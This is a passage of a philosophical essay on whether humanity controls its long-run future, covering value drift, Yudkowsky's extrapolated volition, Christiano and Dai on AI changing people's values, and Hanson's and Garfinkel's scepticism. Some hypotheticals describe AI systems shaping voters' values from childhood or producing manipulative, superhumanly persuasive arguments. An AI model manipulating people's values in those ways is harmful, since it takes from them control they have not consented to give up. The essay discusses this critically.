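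In *On the abolition of man* (2024), Carlsmith responds that he thinks Lewis confuses changing a person's values with changing which people come to exist. Suppose a boulder is rolling towards a button that will create Alice, who cares only about making paperclips. You divert it to another button, which creates Bob, who loves joy and beauty. Alice never existed, so you have not overridden her wishes, as you would have if you had altered her brain while she slept. Carlsmith credits Parfit with the point that our influence on future generations is almost always of this kind.

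Carlsmith also rejects the idea that freedom is a fixed quantity, so that the more one generation uses to shape the next, the less the next has. Suppose he knows that whoever he creates will receive a machine that can make either paperclips or joy, and he creates Bob because he predicts that Bob will choose joy. Carlsmith argues that Bob is as free as any of us. Nobody threatens Bob, no device in his head shocks him when he thinks about paperclips, and he can deliberate for as long as he likes. Similarly, if you discovered that some powerful being had created you because you would pursue your current goals, you could still quit your job or join the circus.

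This is a good defence of Bob's freedom, but it doesn't show that Lewis was wrong about control. If Carlsmith had wanted paperclips, he would have created Alice, and the machine would have made paperclips. The result depended on his wants as well as Bob's, so each of them had some control over it. Defenders of the living-generation view can accept this, since they require only that the living decide, not that they be free of earlier influence.

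This view has a troubling implication. Carlsmith himself worries about a dictator who fills the future entirely with happy copies of himself, all deeply loyal to his regime. Nobody has brainwashed the copies. Suppose they also hold honest elections and may abolish the regime whenever they like. They will vote to keep it every time, and the view as it stands implies that they are in control.

If later generations approve of how earlier ones shaped them, that is only weak evidence that the later generations are in control. Almost anyone is glad to have the values they have, because they judge the matter by those same values. Bob is glad that somebody made him love joy, but Alice would have been just as glad if somebody had made her love paperclips.

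### Commitments over time

The legal scholar Jed Rubenfeld challenges the view in a different way in *Freedom and Time* (2001). He argues that a democracy governs itself by making and keeping lasting commitments, not by following the people's present will. He thinks human freedom itself extends into the past and the future. *Answering the Dispersed Self and Nation* (2015), a response to the book, explains that Rubenfeld is addressing the long-standing puzzle in American law of why nine Supreme Court justices may overturn what a majority wants. If democracy is more than doing what the current majority wants, overruling that majority is not necessarily undemocratic.

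A woman who abandoned every plan as soon as she stopped feeling like it would never qualify as a doctor, and it would be strange to call her especially in control of her life. A society that dropped its plans at every election would have similar trouble keeping a treaty or restoring a forest over sixty years. Each generation might get what it wanted at the time, but nobody would control the society's course over the long run.

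Defenders can reply that people who are able to undo a commitment may choose not to. A generation may keep its grandparents' treaty because it still sees the point of it. Defenders can also question the comparison with the medical student, whose plan is hers because she made it. Jefferson thought that successive generations were as separate as independent nations. If he was right, living people who keep an old commitment against their own wishes are obeying someone else.

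Rubenfeld's account is most convincing over a few decades, when many of the people who made a commitment are still alive and most others share their aims. It is much less convincing after three centuries of value drift, when nobody alive made the commitment or would make it now. But he is right that the living-generation view gives up a kind of control. Each generation could control its own period without humanity, as one continuing body, controlling the direction of its history.

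### Keeping options open

Suppose that in 2100 the whole world votes, fairly and almost unanimously, to hand all later decisions to an institution that nobody can switch off. The voters have decided for themselves, as the view requires, but they have prevented every later generation from doing so. Making the vote more inclusive would not help much because, as Carlsmith notes, even a global democratic process within one generation would involve very few of the people it affected. So the view needs a rule about which options each generation must leave open.

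Jefferson's notion of usufruct already implies such a rule, because a tenant with that right may eat the apples but may not cut down the orchard. *Generational Debt*, an article from the museum at Monticello, his former estate, takes him to mean that people may claim no more of the earth than their fair use of it before they die. That is still vague. Every generation closes off some options, such as by building a city on farmland or letting a language die out, so the rule can't require people to leave everything as they found it.

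Madison's comparison of benefits and burdens offers a more workable rule. The living could restrict later people's options as long as they left those people something worth more. But this requires the two generations to agree about what things are worth. One generation might flood a valley to build a dam, believing that the cheap electricity will benefit its descendants. If those descendants come to care more about wild rivers than about electricity, they will see the dam as a burden. If values change enough, the generations may have no shared way to compare the benefits and burdens.

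A narrower rule avoids this difficulty by requiring each generation to leave the next at least as able to make and undo decisions as it was. Each generation would have to pass on working institutions, accurate knowledge and enough resources to change course. The rule would permit the dam if later people had the means to remove it, and it would forbid the vote of 2100.

If this rule is only a condition on what counts as continued human control, it doesn't stop later people from creating a permanent institution that they sincerely want. The generation that created it would have been in control, but later generations would not be. Enforcing the rule would be difficult without breaking it, because an institution strong enough to stop every generation from doing this would itself be one that no generation could undo.

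### Where the four futures leave the view

This view reverses the preservationists' verdict on Future 1. The founders controlled their world while they lived, but later humans control nothing that the charter covers. Even if they like the charter, they couldn't change it if they didn't. Future 2 is the clearest case of control. Its people have values that we might find baffling, but they made their own decisions and could reverse the ones they inherited.

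In Future 3, the voters can change any policy, so by the test so far humans are in control, however much the AI systems have shaped what they want. Some defenders may accept this, but it fits badly with their view of Future 1. Suppose the founders of Future 1 had let later people amend the charter but told the AI systems to raise every generation so that nobody would want to. The charter would still last for 300 years, with the same provisions and the same effects on people's lives. If an unamendable charter takes control away from the living, it is hard to see how this arrangement gives it back.

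Future 3 differs from this in one respect, because perhaps nobody intended the voters' values to turn out as they did. If so, no hidden founder is in control, but it does not follow that the voters are. Although their votes determine policy, the systems that carry out that policy have also shaped how they vote.

Future 4 also passes the original test, since each generation makes its own laws and chooses for its own children. Carlsmith's answer to Lewis supports this result, because children have no wishes before birth for their parents to override. But the test doesn't distinguish a child designed to be curious from one designed to trust whoever is in power. If the second child approves of what her parents did, that may be because they made her trusting. She may then choose the same disposition for her own children, and this could continue indefinitely without anyone using the power to choose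 differently.

The view therefore needs a condition on how people come by their values. Everyone is influenced by others while growing up, so the condition can't rule out all influence. Carlsmith points out that young children have no settled values for a parent simply to respect, and places a child somewhere between a lump of clay and a fully formed agent. He offers no complete test for acceptable influence on people who already exist, but he thinks it matters whether they consent, understand what they are getting into, and are free to decline. He also thinks the method matters. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views with thought experiments, but not by adjusting his neurons.

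By these standards Future 3 looks doubtful, because systems taught its voters from childhood and the voters may never have had a chance to refuse. Future 4 is harder to judge. The children later learn what their parents did, but nobody could have asked for their consent beforehand. Consent therefore can't be the whole condition, and the children's later approval can't replace it. Defenders of the view still have to explain which ways of shaping a person leave her in control, because her ability to vote and repeal laws doesn't settle that question.

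## The view that what matters is how values change

Maya has never cared about animals for their own sake. She spends months reading about pigs, visiting farms and arguing with her family, and she comes to care about animals and gives up meat. Somebody slips a drug into her twin sister's drink, and her sister wakes up with the same new concern. On the preservation view, neither sister's earlier self controls what she now eats, because her earlier values no longer shape it. On the simplest version of the living-generation view, both sisters are in control, because each decides what to have for dinner. Both views treat the sisters alike, even though Maya changed her own mind and somebody else changed her sister's.

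On the endorsed-change view, whether people stay in control when their values change depends on how the change happens. A person can revise what she ultimately cares about and still be in charge of her life, as long as the change happens in a way her earlier self would accept after learning the relevant facts and thinking the matter through. Such approval is called reflective endorsement. The same may be true of a society. If a country comes to value wild rivers over cheap electricity after decades of open argument, its earlier citizens might accept that the country had learned something. They would be very unlikely to accept the same change if activists had caused it by drugging the water supply.

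This view also draws finer distinctions about Parfit's young Russian, who feared losing his socialist ideals before he inherited his estates. He keeps control of his life if ten years among the peasants lead him to care more about their independence than about equality, for reasons his younger self would have respected, but not if the comforts of his class simply wear his ideals away.

### Whom to ask

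In 2023, the researcher Nora Ammann distinguished legitimate from illegitimate value change. She argued that designers of AI systems can't treat human values as fixed, but also can't accept every change, because some ways of changing people are illegitimate. A designer could go wrong by building a system that pushes people into new values, or one that holds them to the values they had when they first switched it on.

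We can't tell which changes are legitimate just by asking people afterwards. The drugged twin may well be glad of the drug, just as Bob was glad that somebody made him love joy. For the same reason, Carlsmith gives little weight to our being glad that the ancient Greeks didn't make later people more like themselves. He thinks we should first ask whether the Greeks themselves would be glad, on reflection, that they didn't make us more Greek.

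Aristotle defended slavery. If an explanation of why slavery is wrong would have convinced him, then preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards. If abolition would still have horrified him after he understood everything, he would not have endorsed the change. Carlsmith suspects that the Greeks would be less horrified than Hanson supposes, though Hanson denies that reasoning had much to do with past changes in values.

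People's initial horror at a change in values doesn't settle whether the change is bad. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) imagines Americans of 1800 seeing the America of 2000. He thinks even most abolitionists would recoil from interracial marriage, and some might wonder whether abolition was a good idea if it led to that. He expects something about any good future to horrify us too, and asks whether the past should have a veto over the future. On the endorsed-change view it should not, at least if the veto is just a first reaction. That answer doesn't cover people who have understood the change and still reject the way it came about.

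Nobody can carry out Carlsmith's test on the Greeks, and they would not all have given the same answer. An enslaved Athenian might have welcomed abolition without any reflection. Passing the test also wouldn't show that the Greeks controlled what happened. If they would have approved of how values changed over the next two thousand years, but could have done nothing about it had they disapproved, they were merely lucky. Earlier people have control only if the way values change depends on what they would accept. Several proposals are meant to create this dependence.

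### Extrapolated volition

Yudkowsky proposes that a superintelligent AI work out what humanity would want under better conditions and act on that. In his first example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. His decision is to take box A, but Yudkowsky says Fred's "volition" is to have box B, because he would choose it if he knew where the diamond was.

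The AI would do the same for harder questions. It would model what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had spent longer growing up together. The third condition matters when people have desires they reject. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, though he says he is protecting others, and he sincerely hopes to become someone who hates nobody. The AI would predict that a less hateful Fred would be appalled by the plan, so it would not count killing Steve as part of his volition. The fourth condition matters because people's values develop through contact with others, so the AI shouldn't model each person as if he had done all his thinking alone.

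The AI would then look for agreement among these extrapolated people. Yudkowsky describes three things that should make it cautious. "Spread" is unpredictability in what someone would come to want. "Muddle" is self-contradiction, as when Fred would complain whether or not he got a banana. "Distance" is how hard it would be to explain the result to the person as she is now. A strong, settled wish held by 10 per cent of humanity might outweigh a weak, muddled one held by 60 per cent.

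The AI would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. If our distant future selves would probably value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we can't follow, that may be a reason to stop anyone from destroying all the cheesecakes, but it is no reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now. Where the future depended on decisions humanity had not yet made, the AI would leave the options open. If people's wishes were too chaotic to extrapolate at all, the attempt should fail visibly and harmlessly.

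Yudkowsky was still revising these rules as he wrote, and he did not intend the process to govern for ever. It would first work out what people would want in its place, which could be a constitution, another kind of AI or no AI at all. He also expected a gradual shift to direct voting as people learned enough for their decisions to match their volitions. This is why he described the plan as keeping humanity in charge of its own destiny.

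This requires an AI that can overrule what people say they want. Yudkowsky accepts that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, we shouldn't trust a politician who claims to be following Fred's true wishes. Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligence, which might predict Fred far better than any politician could. But Fred couldn't check that the future really depended on what he would want on reflection. If the AI predicted wrongly, he would have lost control while being told that he had kept it.

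### Reflecting before acting

A less machine-centred proposal, associated with Toby Ord and MacAskill, is a "long reflection". Humanity would first make itself safe from catastrophe, then spend a long time, perhaps centuries, working out what it wants before doing anything irreversible. Living people would do the thinking, so nobody would need to trust a prediction of their conclusions. MacAskill told the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours that although he is a moral philosopher, he has "no clue" what a good society of humans and trillions of AI beings would look like. If he is right about how little anyone knows, humanity has a good reason to wait.

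But people with different values disagree about which acts are irreversible. Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, gives the example of a negative utilitarian, who thinks that only reducing suffering matters. She might believe she ought to spend everything she has on preventing the technological progress that leads to space settlement, and she would then see a year spent on anything else as an irreversible loss. When people are slightly unsure what they value, they can avoid irreversible acts by avoiding whatever any of the likely answers would forbid. When they are very unsure, almost any act, including waiting, could be irreversible by some standard.

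The people reflecting would also have to earn a living, defend themselves and argue with their neighbours, all of which could change their values. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, therefore proposes separating deliberation from competition. Deliberation includes learning about the world, settling disagreements and working out what we want. Competition includes making money, fighting wars and running advertisements. It tends to select people and ideas for their ability to win, whether or not anyone would endorse them on reflection.

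In *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano proposes protecting deliberation by having AI systems compete on people's behalf while the people think. The alternative, agreeing to pause competition, would be hard for rivals to arrange. The systems would acquire money, security and other resources that their owners could later use for many purposes. If they were good enough at this, a religious community and a secular one could each take decades to think without losing ground to the other, and neither would have to adopt whatever beliefs won the most converts.

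The separation would be hard to maintain because people deliberate partly by talking to each other. If Alice talks to Bob, she needs to know whether he or his AI is reasoning in good faith or trying to manipulate her. Once persuasion becomes powerful enough, small groups whose members trust one another might still think well together but be unable to share what they learn with outsiders. Competing systems would also need some idea of what resources their owners will eventually want, so people might have to give provisional answers long before they had finished thinking.

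Competition can also correct mistakes. In the discussion of *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, Christiano described a rosy view in which a few groups would go wrong and competition would weed them out, and a pessimistic view in which nearly everyone would go wrong without competition. He told a critic that he saw little empirical support for the fear that many groups would backslide permanently.

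### Dai and Christiano on well-meaning AI

Christiano and Dai argued in late 2018 about how much AI would threaten people's values even if it was trying to help them. Christiano had defined an AI system as aligned with a person if it tries to do what that person wants. This definition concerns the system's motives, so an aligned assistant might mistakenly buy apples for someone who prefers oranges.

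Dai worried that such an assistant might also change what people want. It could give them power faster than they could develop morally, or offer them pleasures that parts of their minds could not resist. It could sincerely look for ways to improve their lives and find options that appeal to them only because of flaws in their judgement. It could also produce, even at their request, moral arguments that were wrong but extremely persuasive.

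Dai thought that the existential risk from well-motivated AI corrupting human values was comparable to the risk from badly motivated AI. He put both above 20 per cent, conditional on superhuman AI within 20 subjective years. (Subjective years roughly measure how much thought and change takes place, so one calendar year could contain several of them if AI speeds things up.)

Christiano thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that AI would become solidly superhuman within 20 years, and estimated that if it did, misalignment would destroy perhaps 20 per cent of the future's value. A third of 20 per cent, spread over 20 years, is about 0.3 per cent of the future's value a year. He thought that other work on how society's values develop would be perhaps a tenth as cost-effective as work on alignment.

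He gave two main reasons. First, if alignment works, people who care about value drift already have a reasonable idea of how to avoid it, by keeping their thinking away from competition. In the extreme case, someone could reflect in a sealed room, at her own pace, while AI systems looked after her resources until she was ready to take charge. Second, most people don't care about preventing drift, so a better understanding of how to prevent it would help only a few.

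Dai asked how such widespread indifference could be compatible with a loss of only 2 per cent from drift. He seems to have got this figure by taking a tenth of Christiano's 20 per cent. Christiano answered that the factor of ten was an estimate of cost-effectiveness, not of the total value at risk, so 2 per cent was not his estimate of the loss. (He had earlier sketched a case in which a single generation's unendorsed change could halve the future's value, though he stressed that it needed several uncertain steps.) He added that indifference lowers the returns to research on drift, though it may raise the returns to advocacy. Dai replied that indifference might instead make the research more valuable, because it gives AI designers more influence over what people come to value. He also thought it would be easier to persuade a few designers to build protective systems than to persuade all their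 users to demand them.

Dai and Christiano disagreed less than this suggests. Dai guessed that about 20 people were working full-time on AI motivation and nobody on the corruption of values. He said that even if the second risk were ten times smaller, it would seem to justify at least two people. Christiano was happy with a ratio of about ten to one.

These numbers are rough judgements about how much good might be lost, not measurements of control. But neither man disputed that obedient AI could leave people with values they would not have endorsed, which is what matters for the endorsed-change view. Christiano later described alignment as one step towards separating deliberation from competition. Dai has continued to argue that progress in philosophy matters, because AI that is good at everything else but bad at philosophy could speed up change without helping people judge it.

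### Many possible end points

Even if everyone could reflect for as long as they liked, without manipulation, they might still reach different conclusions. In *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) ask whether most people with power, under reasonably good conditions, would come to understand accurately what makes the future good and be significantly motivated to pursue it. They also ask how likely we are to reach such conditions.

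Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that values will converge. If there are moral truths that hold whatever anyone thinks, the correct view might be too alien to motivate people who discovered it. If there are no such truths, people who begin with different values have little reason to end up with the same highly specific ones. They see more hope in partial agreement combined with trade, in which a minority who care about doing good bargain for what matters most to them, though threats and extortion could undo the gains.

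They are about how good the future will be, and control does not require everyone to agree. A Buddhist and a libertarian can each endorse how their own values developed and still want different things. For collective control, though, they would need a way of settling their differences that both could accept on reflection, and they may not agree on one.

A single person's reflection may also have several end points. As the example of the founders' stored minds showed, the order in which people hear arguments can affect what they conclude. A person could hear ten arguments in 3,628,800 different orders. If most of those orders led to the same conclusion, the order wouldn't matter much. But suppose that half made Maya a vegetarian and half left her eating meat, and that she would endorse her reasoning either way. Her reflection would then rule out some results, but it wouldn't settle whether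 she should eat meat.

If chance decides which argument Maya hears first, nobody controls which of the two outcomes she reaches. A tutor who knows where each order leads could choose for her, without telling her anything false or leaving out any argument. She would approve of every step, but he would have decided where she ended up. Reflective endorsement must therefore cover how people encounter their reasons, as well as the reasons themselves. Maya might accept a tutor who picked the order that was easiest to follow, but reject one who picked it for where it led.

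### Somebody has to choose the process

Yudkowsky concedes that handing decisions to humanity is itself a decision. The programmers would have to define the first process for extrapolating people's wishes. That process could rewrite itself, but different starting definitions might still lead to different final ones, each the best by its own standard. He doesn't mind this as long as we end up somewhere nice to live. But his reply only concerns whether the outcome would be good. If the programmers' choice of definition determined which of several futures humanity got, they would control that part of the outcome, even if they were trying hard not to.

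The researcher Vladimir Nesov asked Dai and Christiano a related question. If the values of those in charge change, how can anyone ensure that the change stays good by the original standard, unless something with the original values remains in control? The endorsed-change view therefore seems to be another version of the preservation view, one that preserves people's ideas about how anyone should come to want things rather than what they want.

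People's standards for how values should change can also change. A devout Puritan in 1650 might have accepted a moral change only if it came from a better reading of scripture. He would reject many of today's values even if people had reached them by careful argument, because he would reject the kind of argument they used. Defenders of the view could reply that he would accept secular arguments after enough reflection, but they would then need to say what counts as reflection for him, and they might be relying on their own standards instead of his.

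Another version requires only that each generation endorse the changes that produce the next one. Over 300 years, this might involve twelve generations, each accepting a modest change. If the first generation could see the whole sequence, it might still reject the twelfth's values and the way people came to hold them. Step-by-step approval resembles the living-generation view, because each generation judges by its own standards. Requiring the first generation to approve the whole sequence is closer to the preservation view. Defenders have to choose between these two requirements, and the choice affects who is in control.

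I think the return of preservation weakens the view less than it first appears to.

A rule that people should learn the facts, hear the objections and be free to refuse a change leaves far more undecided than a charter of fixed values. It also lets people correct some of their own mistakes, including mistakes about how to think. But particular people still chose the rule, and they can't justify it to someone who rejects it by appealing to the rule itself.

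### People who would rather not reflect

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, thinks many people would reject this view. He imagines a future in which AI systems do broadly what people want, no small group has seized power, and nobody needs to work to survive. Governments neither force people to hear other views nor let them cut themselves off completely. In that future, AI would still make the outside world more frightening, because any advertisement, film or flirtation might be a superhuman effort to influence someone. It would also make isolation easier. A religious family could have ten thousand good novels that fit its beliefs, an excellent tutor who never mentions evolution, and software that monitors everything the children read.

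Shlegeris describes a pastor who asks an AI system what more contact with AI will do to his congregation. It answers that they will keep their faith if they use AI to defend it, and lose it otherwise. The pastor asks how to defend it, and some of the congregation follow the AI's plan for a very long time. If ageing has also ended, the elders who made the rules in 2025 could still be enforcing them in 3025. Shlegeris imagines a Christian homeschool co-op still meeting every Wednesday in the year 3000 to teach that the Earth is less than ten thousand years old.

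Many of Shlegeris's friends expect such people to change their minds once they think carefully. He replies that most people will give up the principle of believing what they would believe if they were better informed before they give up a belief central to their identity. If a superintelligent AI tells them their faith is unfounded, he expects them to find another AI. He isn't confident that this future will happen, and his evidence is mostly his sense of how people think. But the endorsed-change view would have a problem even if only a few large communities behaved this way.

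It is unclear whether the homeschoolers are in control of their future. They are getting what they say they want, but they have arranged never to find out whether they would want it if they knew more. Yudkowsky calls Fred's wish for box A muddled if Fred refuses to consider that the diamond might be in box B, yet would be indignant to find box A empty. Some of the congregation may likewise want their faith to be true as well as lasting, and would feel cheated if they learned that it was false. Others may care more about remaining faithful than about being right, and would still say so after hearing every objection.

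The second group could endorse, on reflection, their refusal to reflect any further, so on this view they can count as being in control. But the tutor and the software began to shape their children before the children could weigh the objections, and the parents' endorsement is no substitute for the children's own.

### What the view implies about the four futures

In Future 1, the charter carries out the founders' decisions for 300 years, even where those differ from their volitions. If they chose a provision out of ignorance and would have dropped it had they known more, enforcing it is like handing Fred box A. The founders keep control only over provisions that they would still want to be permanent after thinking them through. These might include a ban on certain weapons, but probably not a detailed code for family life, since many founders would accept that later people might learn something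 about families.

On this view, whether humans kept control in Future 2 depends on how their values changed. Nobody forced or tricked anyone into new values, but the change could still have happened in different ways. If people argued, experimented and learned from the results, in ways we would accept, then humans kept control even though their values have little in common with ours. If values followed fashion, or whatever helped one group outcompete another, we might reject the process even if nobody lied. And if nothing could have corrected the process had it gone wrong, it would be a matter of luck whether we approved of it.

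Future 3 probably involves a loss of control, even though its votes are honest. For generations, AI systems have shaped what voters want, and few people today would accept that on reflection unless they knew what the systems were doing and could stop it. This judgment would change if the systems taught people how to examine arguments, including arguments against the systems, and if each generation could turn to other teachers. Some human teachers already teach this way, and few people think that pupils who change their minds in class have lost control of their lives.

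In Future 4, the children's approval of their own design again shows little. Today's parents might well endorse the dispositions they choose for their own children, but they might not endorse what those children choose for theirs, or the result after twelve rounds of choices. Much also depends on which dispositions parents choose. Curious children would be able to question the practice, so a later generation could notice a mistake and reverse it, while a line of children designed to be trusting might never do so.

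## The view that no generation has ever controlled the long-run future

The preservation, living-generation and endorsed-change views differ on whose wants must shape the future for humans to control it, but all three assume that somebody's wants could shape it. Sceptics reply that no generation has ever had that kind of control. If they are right, humanity has never had the control over its future that some people fear AI will make it lose.

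### Nobody chose farming

Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, argues that nobody decided ten thousand years ago that farming would replace hunting and gathering, or that large states, widespread slavery, more disease and stricter hierarchies would follow. Nobody seems to have chosen industrial society either, or even understood it as it arrived. Garfinkel concludes that no generation really gets to choose the future as long as there is strong competition or a lot of random drift.

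*Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, a paper by Assadi that Garfinkel supervised, explains how competition could have spread farming. Farmers got more food from the same area of land, so their societies grew larger and tended to win fights over territory. Over thousands of years, hunter-gatherers moved away, died or took up farming themselves. Early farmers were more malnourished and diseased than foragers, so most people would probably have rejected the change if they could have. But a band that rejected it risked losing its land to neighbours who didn't. Assadi argues that nobody chose agriculture, so it wasn't really a mistake, though the writer Jared Diamond called it the worst in human history.

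Assadi calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction that almost no one would have chosen. A compromise that leaves every powerful group a little dissatisfied doesn't qualify, since those groups could have agreed to it. Garfinkel's claim is broader because it also covers changes that no one chose but that people might welcome.

Garfinkel allows for exceptions, such as the early Christians, whose influence has lasted a long time. Someone discussing the argument with him pointed out that vegetarianism has been much more common in India than in China for centuries, even though southern China has a similar climate and crops. Garfinkel agreed that cultural differences can persist and matter, but he thinks technology and economics matter more over very long periods. He guesses that without technological and economic change, the average society of 1000 AD would have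 differed less than half as much from that of 10,000 BC as it did. In any case, a lasting cultural difference is evidence of control only if it lasted because somebody wanted it to.

### What people might fear instead

Garfinkel suggests three clearer ways to express the worry about AI. The first is that even the most powerful people might have unusually little influence over their own lives and the world around them. The second is that future people might be unusually dissatisfied with the world they live in. The third is that humanity may soon have, and might miss, a rare opportunity to take control of its future by coordinating closely and then making some things permanent.

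The first of these is about individuals. In the film *The Matrix*, machines keep people in a simulated world. Garfinkel suggests that foragers twenty thousand years ago may have had hardly more say over the distant future than these people do, but they had far more say over their own lives.

All three could happen even if AI systems did roughly what their users intended. Garfinkel compares a missed opportunity to coordinate with the failure of the Baruch Plan, a proposal for international control of nuclear weapons. The plan failed much more because of politics than because of the design of the bombs.

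He also separates whether the outcome will be worse from whether we will have less freedom to choose it. He thinks AI could lead to a future much worse by our standards than farming was by the standards of hunter-gatherers. But hunter-gatherers had no say in the spread of farming, so a worse outcome would not by itself mean that people had less control than before. One person who had disagreed with him realised that they had been using "humanity" to mean only people alive today, as the preservation view does.

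### Obedient AI for everyone

Every person could control an AI system without humanity as a whole controlling what the systems do. Suppose 100 boats share a fishing ground, and each owner has an AI system that does exactly what she asks. An extra tonne of fish earns an owner £1,000 now but reduces the value of the fleet's future catches by £3,000, or £30 per boat. Each owner therefore gains £970 by ordering the extra tonne, whatever the others do. If all 100 order it, each gains £1,000 and loses £3,000, which leaves every owner £2,000 worse off.

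Although each owner controls her own boat, nobody controls what happens to the fish. To control that, the owners need a way to decide together and hold one another to the decision. Assadi describes how fishers in Alanya, Turkey, managed this in the 1970s. They limited the number of licences, divided the water into numbered spots and drew lots for them. Each boat then moved along one spot a day, and the fishers enforced the rules themselves.

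Similarly, every company might prefer to keep human managers but replace them because its rivals have switched to cheaper AI. After a few generations, people who grew up in that economy might value work, rank and family differently, though no company had set out to change anyone's values. AI that obeys its owners could help them agree to stop replacing managers, but it could also help each of them compete harder.

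### A minority that becomes the majority

The future can also change direction without anyone being forced or giving in to competitors. Suppose 1 per cent of people follow a way of life that involves large families, and their numbers grow 2 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. At first there is one of them for every 99 other people. After t years, that ratio has grown by a factor of e^(0.02t), so the group reaches half the population when

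e^(0.02t) = 99, which gives t = ln 99 / 0.02 ≈ 230 years.

After another 230 years, the group makes up 99 per cent of the population.

Everyone in this example may have had the family they wanted. The outcome depended on what people wanted for their own households, but nobody had to want anything in particular for the world. The group would have a better claim to have controlled the outcome if it had raised large families to take over.

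Robin Hanson expects something like this to happen. In *Our Big Oops*, from February 2025, he writes that insular religious groups such as the Amish and the Haredim have been doubling every twenty years and would dominate the world within a few centuries. If the rest of the population stayed the same size, a group that began as one person in 10,000 and doubled at that rate would make up half the population in about 266 years. Such projections require the difference in growth to last. It would shrink if many of the children left, if parents in the group began to want smaller families, or if other people began to want larger ones.

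### Descendants who would be unaligned anyway

In 2023 Hanson argued that our descendants would not share our values even if nobody built advanced AI. First, anthropologists have shown that people can grow up with very different values and customs. Second, cultures have changed a great deal over the last 100,000 years, at about the same pace as technology and the economy. Third, that pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold in the next century or so. He concluded that our descendants will probably soon have very different values, beliefs and behaviour, which would make them "unaligned" in the language of AI safety. If this happens quickly enough, some of us will still be alive and in conflict with people more powerful than we are.

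Hanson puts the world economy's current doubling time at roughly 15 years. If the economy grew fifty times as fast, it would double in under four months. If cultural change sped up equally, ten years would bring as much of it as 500 years do now.

The second premise is the easiest to doubt. Cultures may have changed with the economy because people had to live and work differently as it grew. If AI systems did most of the work, the economy could double every few months while many people's daily lives changed much more slowly. The third premise is a forecast that Hanson bases on past accelerations.

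Even if all the premises are true, they show only that our descendants will be different, not that nobody will have chosen the difference. Hanson closes this gap by claiming that people rarely change their values because of arguments and mostly go along with the world as it changes. He also thinks that if people in the past had understood what was coming, they would probably have voted against most of the changes.

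In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children*, Hanson extends the argument to AI systems. He counts them as descendants because people are giving them human culture, including friendship, art, law and democracy. He compares fearing them with forbidding anyone to leave Earth in case people in space one day outnumber those on the ground. His argument might persuade someone to identify with future AI systems, but it doesn't show that anybody alive today would control what those systems did.

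### Whether core values stay fixed

In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, the game designer Frank Lantz paraphrases a conversation in which Katja Grace challenges Hanson's first premise. Grace suggests that people's instrumental values, what they want as a means to something else, change a lot, while core values such as experiencing happiness change much less. Hanson replies that, by our standards, ancient people cared little about happiness. He also doubts that people know which of their values are core ones. For example, someone who wants both to make profits and to be liked may be unable to tell which they want for the sake of the other.

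Hanson then asks how general a core value is supposed to be. A person who loves one song may not mind losing it if people still like hip hop, or losing hip hop if people still like music. They may not even mind losing music if people enjoy something else that is complex, difficult and expressive. Hanson sees no principle for deciding where to stop. Grace answers that people have a reason to preserve whatever they do value. She may not know exactly what she cares about most deeply, but she is fairly sure that a world where nothing happens except a number growing in a ledger would lack it.

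Grace's reply is reasonable, since people can recognise some losses without a complete theory of what they value. But even if she is right that core values stay fixed, it doesn't follow that anyone controls the future. If biology has kept people caring about happiness for 100,000 years, later generations share that value without any earlier generation having arranged it.

Biology matters more when people compare human descendants with AI. Garfinkel thinks human biology at least strongly biases people towards certain values, and AI systems need not share them. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz tells Hanson that he would be mostly fine with a galaxy run on the values of China in 2000 BC because of how biological humans work. Hanson sees no obvious limits to human plasticity and expects genetic engineering to increase it. He also thinks early AI systems will have values close to ours because they will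 take on roles that humans have held.

If Garfinkel and Mowshowitz are right, a future shaped by AI systems could be much stranger than one shaped by humans. That is a good reason to worry more about AI than about our grandchildren. But it concerns how bad the outcome might be, and sceptics can accept it without agreeing that humans used to be in control.

### Too little competition

In the conversations that Lantz paraphrases, Hanson describes competition between cultures as the main force behind past changes in values. In his more recent writing, he argues that this competition has become too weak. Nations absorbed hundreds of thousands of distinct peasant cultures, and a single elite culture has since spread across the world. Cultures rarely die out now because of peace, health and wealth. People also admire activists who push for large changes that are mostly unrelated to a culture's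 survival.

Hanson calls the result cultural drift, a narrower term than value drift because it covers only changes in norms and status that selection fails to correct. In *Cultural Drift Of Digital Minds*, he says it is plausible, though not obvious, that such changes now move cultures away from what helps them survive. He blames drift for falling fertility, and expects shrinking populations to eventually halt innovation. Fertile religious groups would then take over, grow rich and peaceful, and begin to drift themselves. In an October 2026 post, he warned that civilisations may keep falling and rising indefinitely unless people find ways to drive adaptation other than mass death and fragmentation.

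Most of his remedies would strengthen selection again. In *AI Solution to Cultural Drift?*, he hopes that capitalism will run most of the AI world and make AI cultures adapt. Because people could copy digital minds quickly, he expects wages to fall to subsistence, which would expose those minds to the pressures that poor people faced centuries ago. In *the end of culture*, he suggests that people might come to value adaptation directly. Markets could estimate how well small groups would do in the long run, and governments could use those estimates.

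Garfinkel named competition and random drift as the two obstacles to choosing the future, and Hanson would reduce drift by increasing competition. He accepts this, and has written that most possible solutions to cultural drift offer humanity little conscious collective control over its future. The government that used market estimates might be an exception, since people would at least have chosen its goal, but those people would have to accept whatever values helped their group survive.

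### Control that nobody has used yet

People can lose an opportunity that they have never taken. A fifteen-year-old has never voted, but she loses something if her country abolishes elections. In reply to Garfinkel, several people suggested that misaligned AI threatens humanity's potential to control its future in much the same way. One of them went further, claiming that AI will take control one way or another, so deciding how this happens is humanity's first and last chance to control its future. This person admitted that the stronger claim was less likely to be true, but thought the stakes were high enough that they could justify basing most work on AI risk on the assumption that it is.

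This reply requires a real potential for control, which most earlier generations probably lacked. Stone Age bands on different continents could not have agreed about farming. Assadi says that the technology for a world government that could solve such problems did not exist for most of history, so humanity's past failures to choose are limited evidence about its future.

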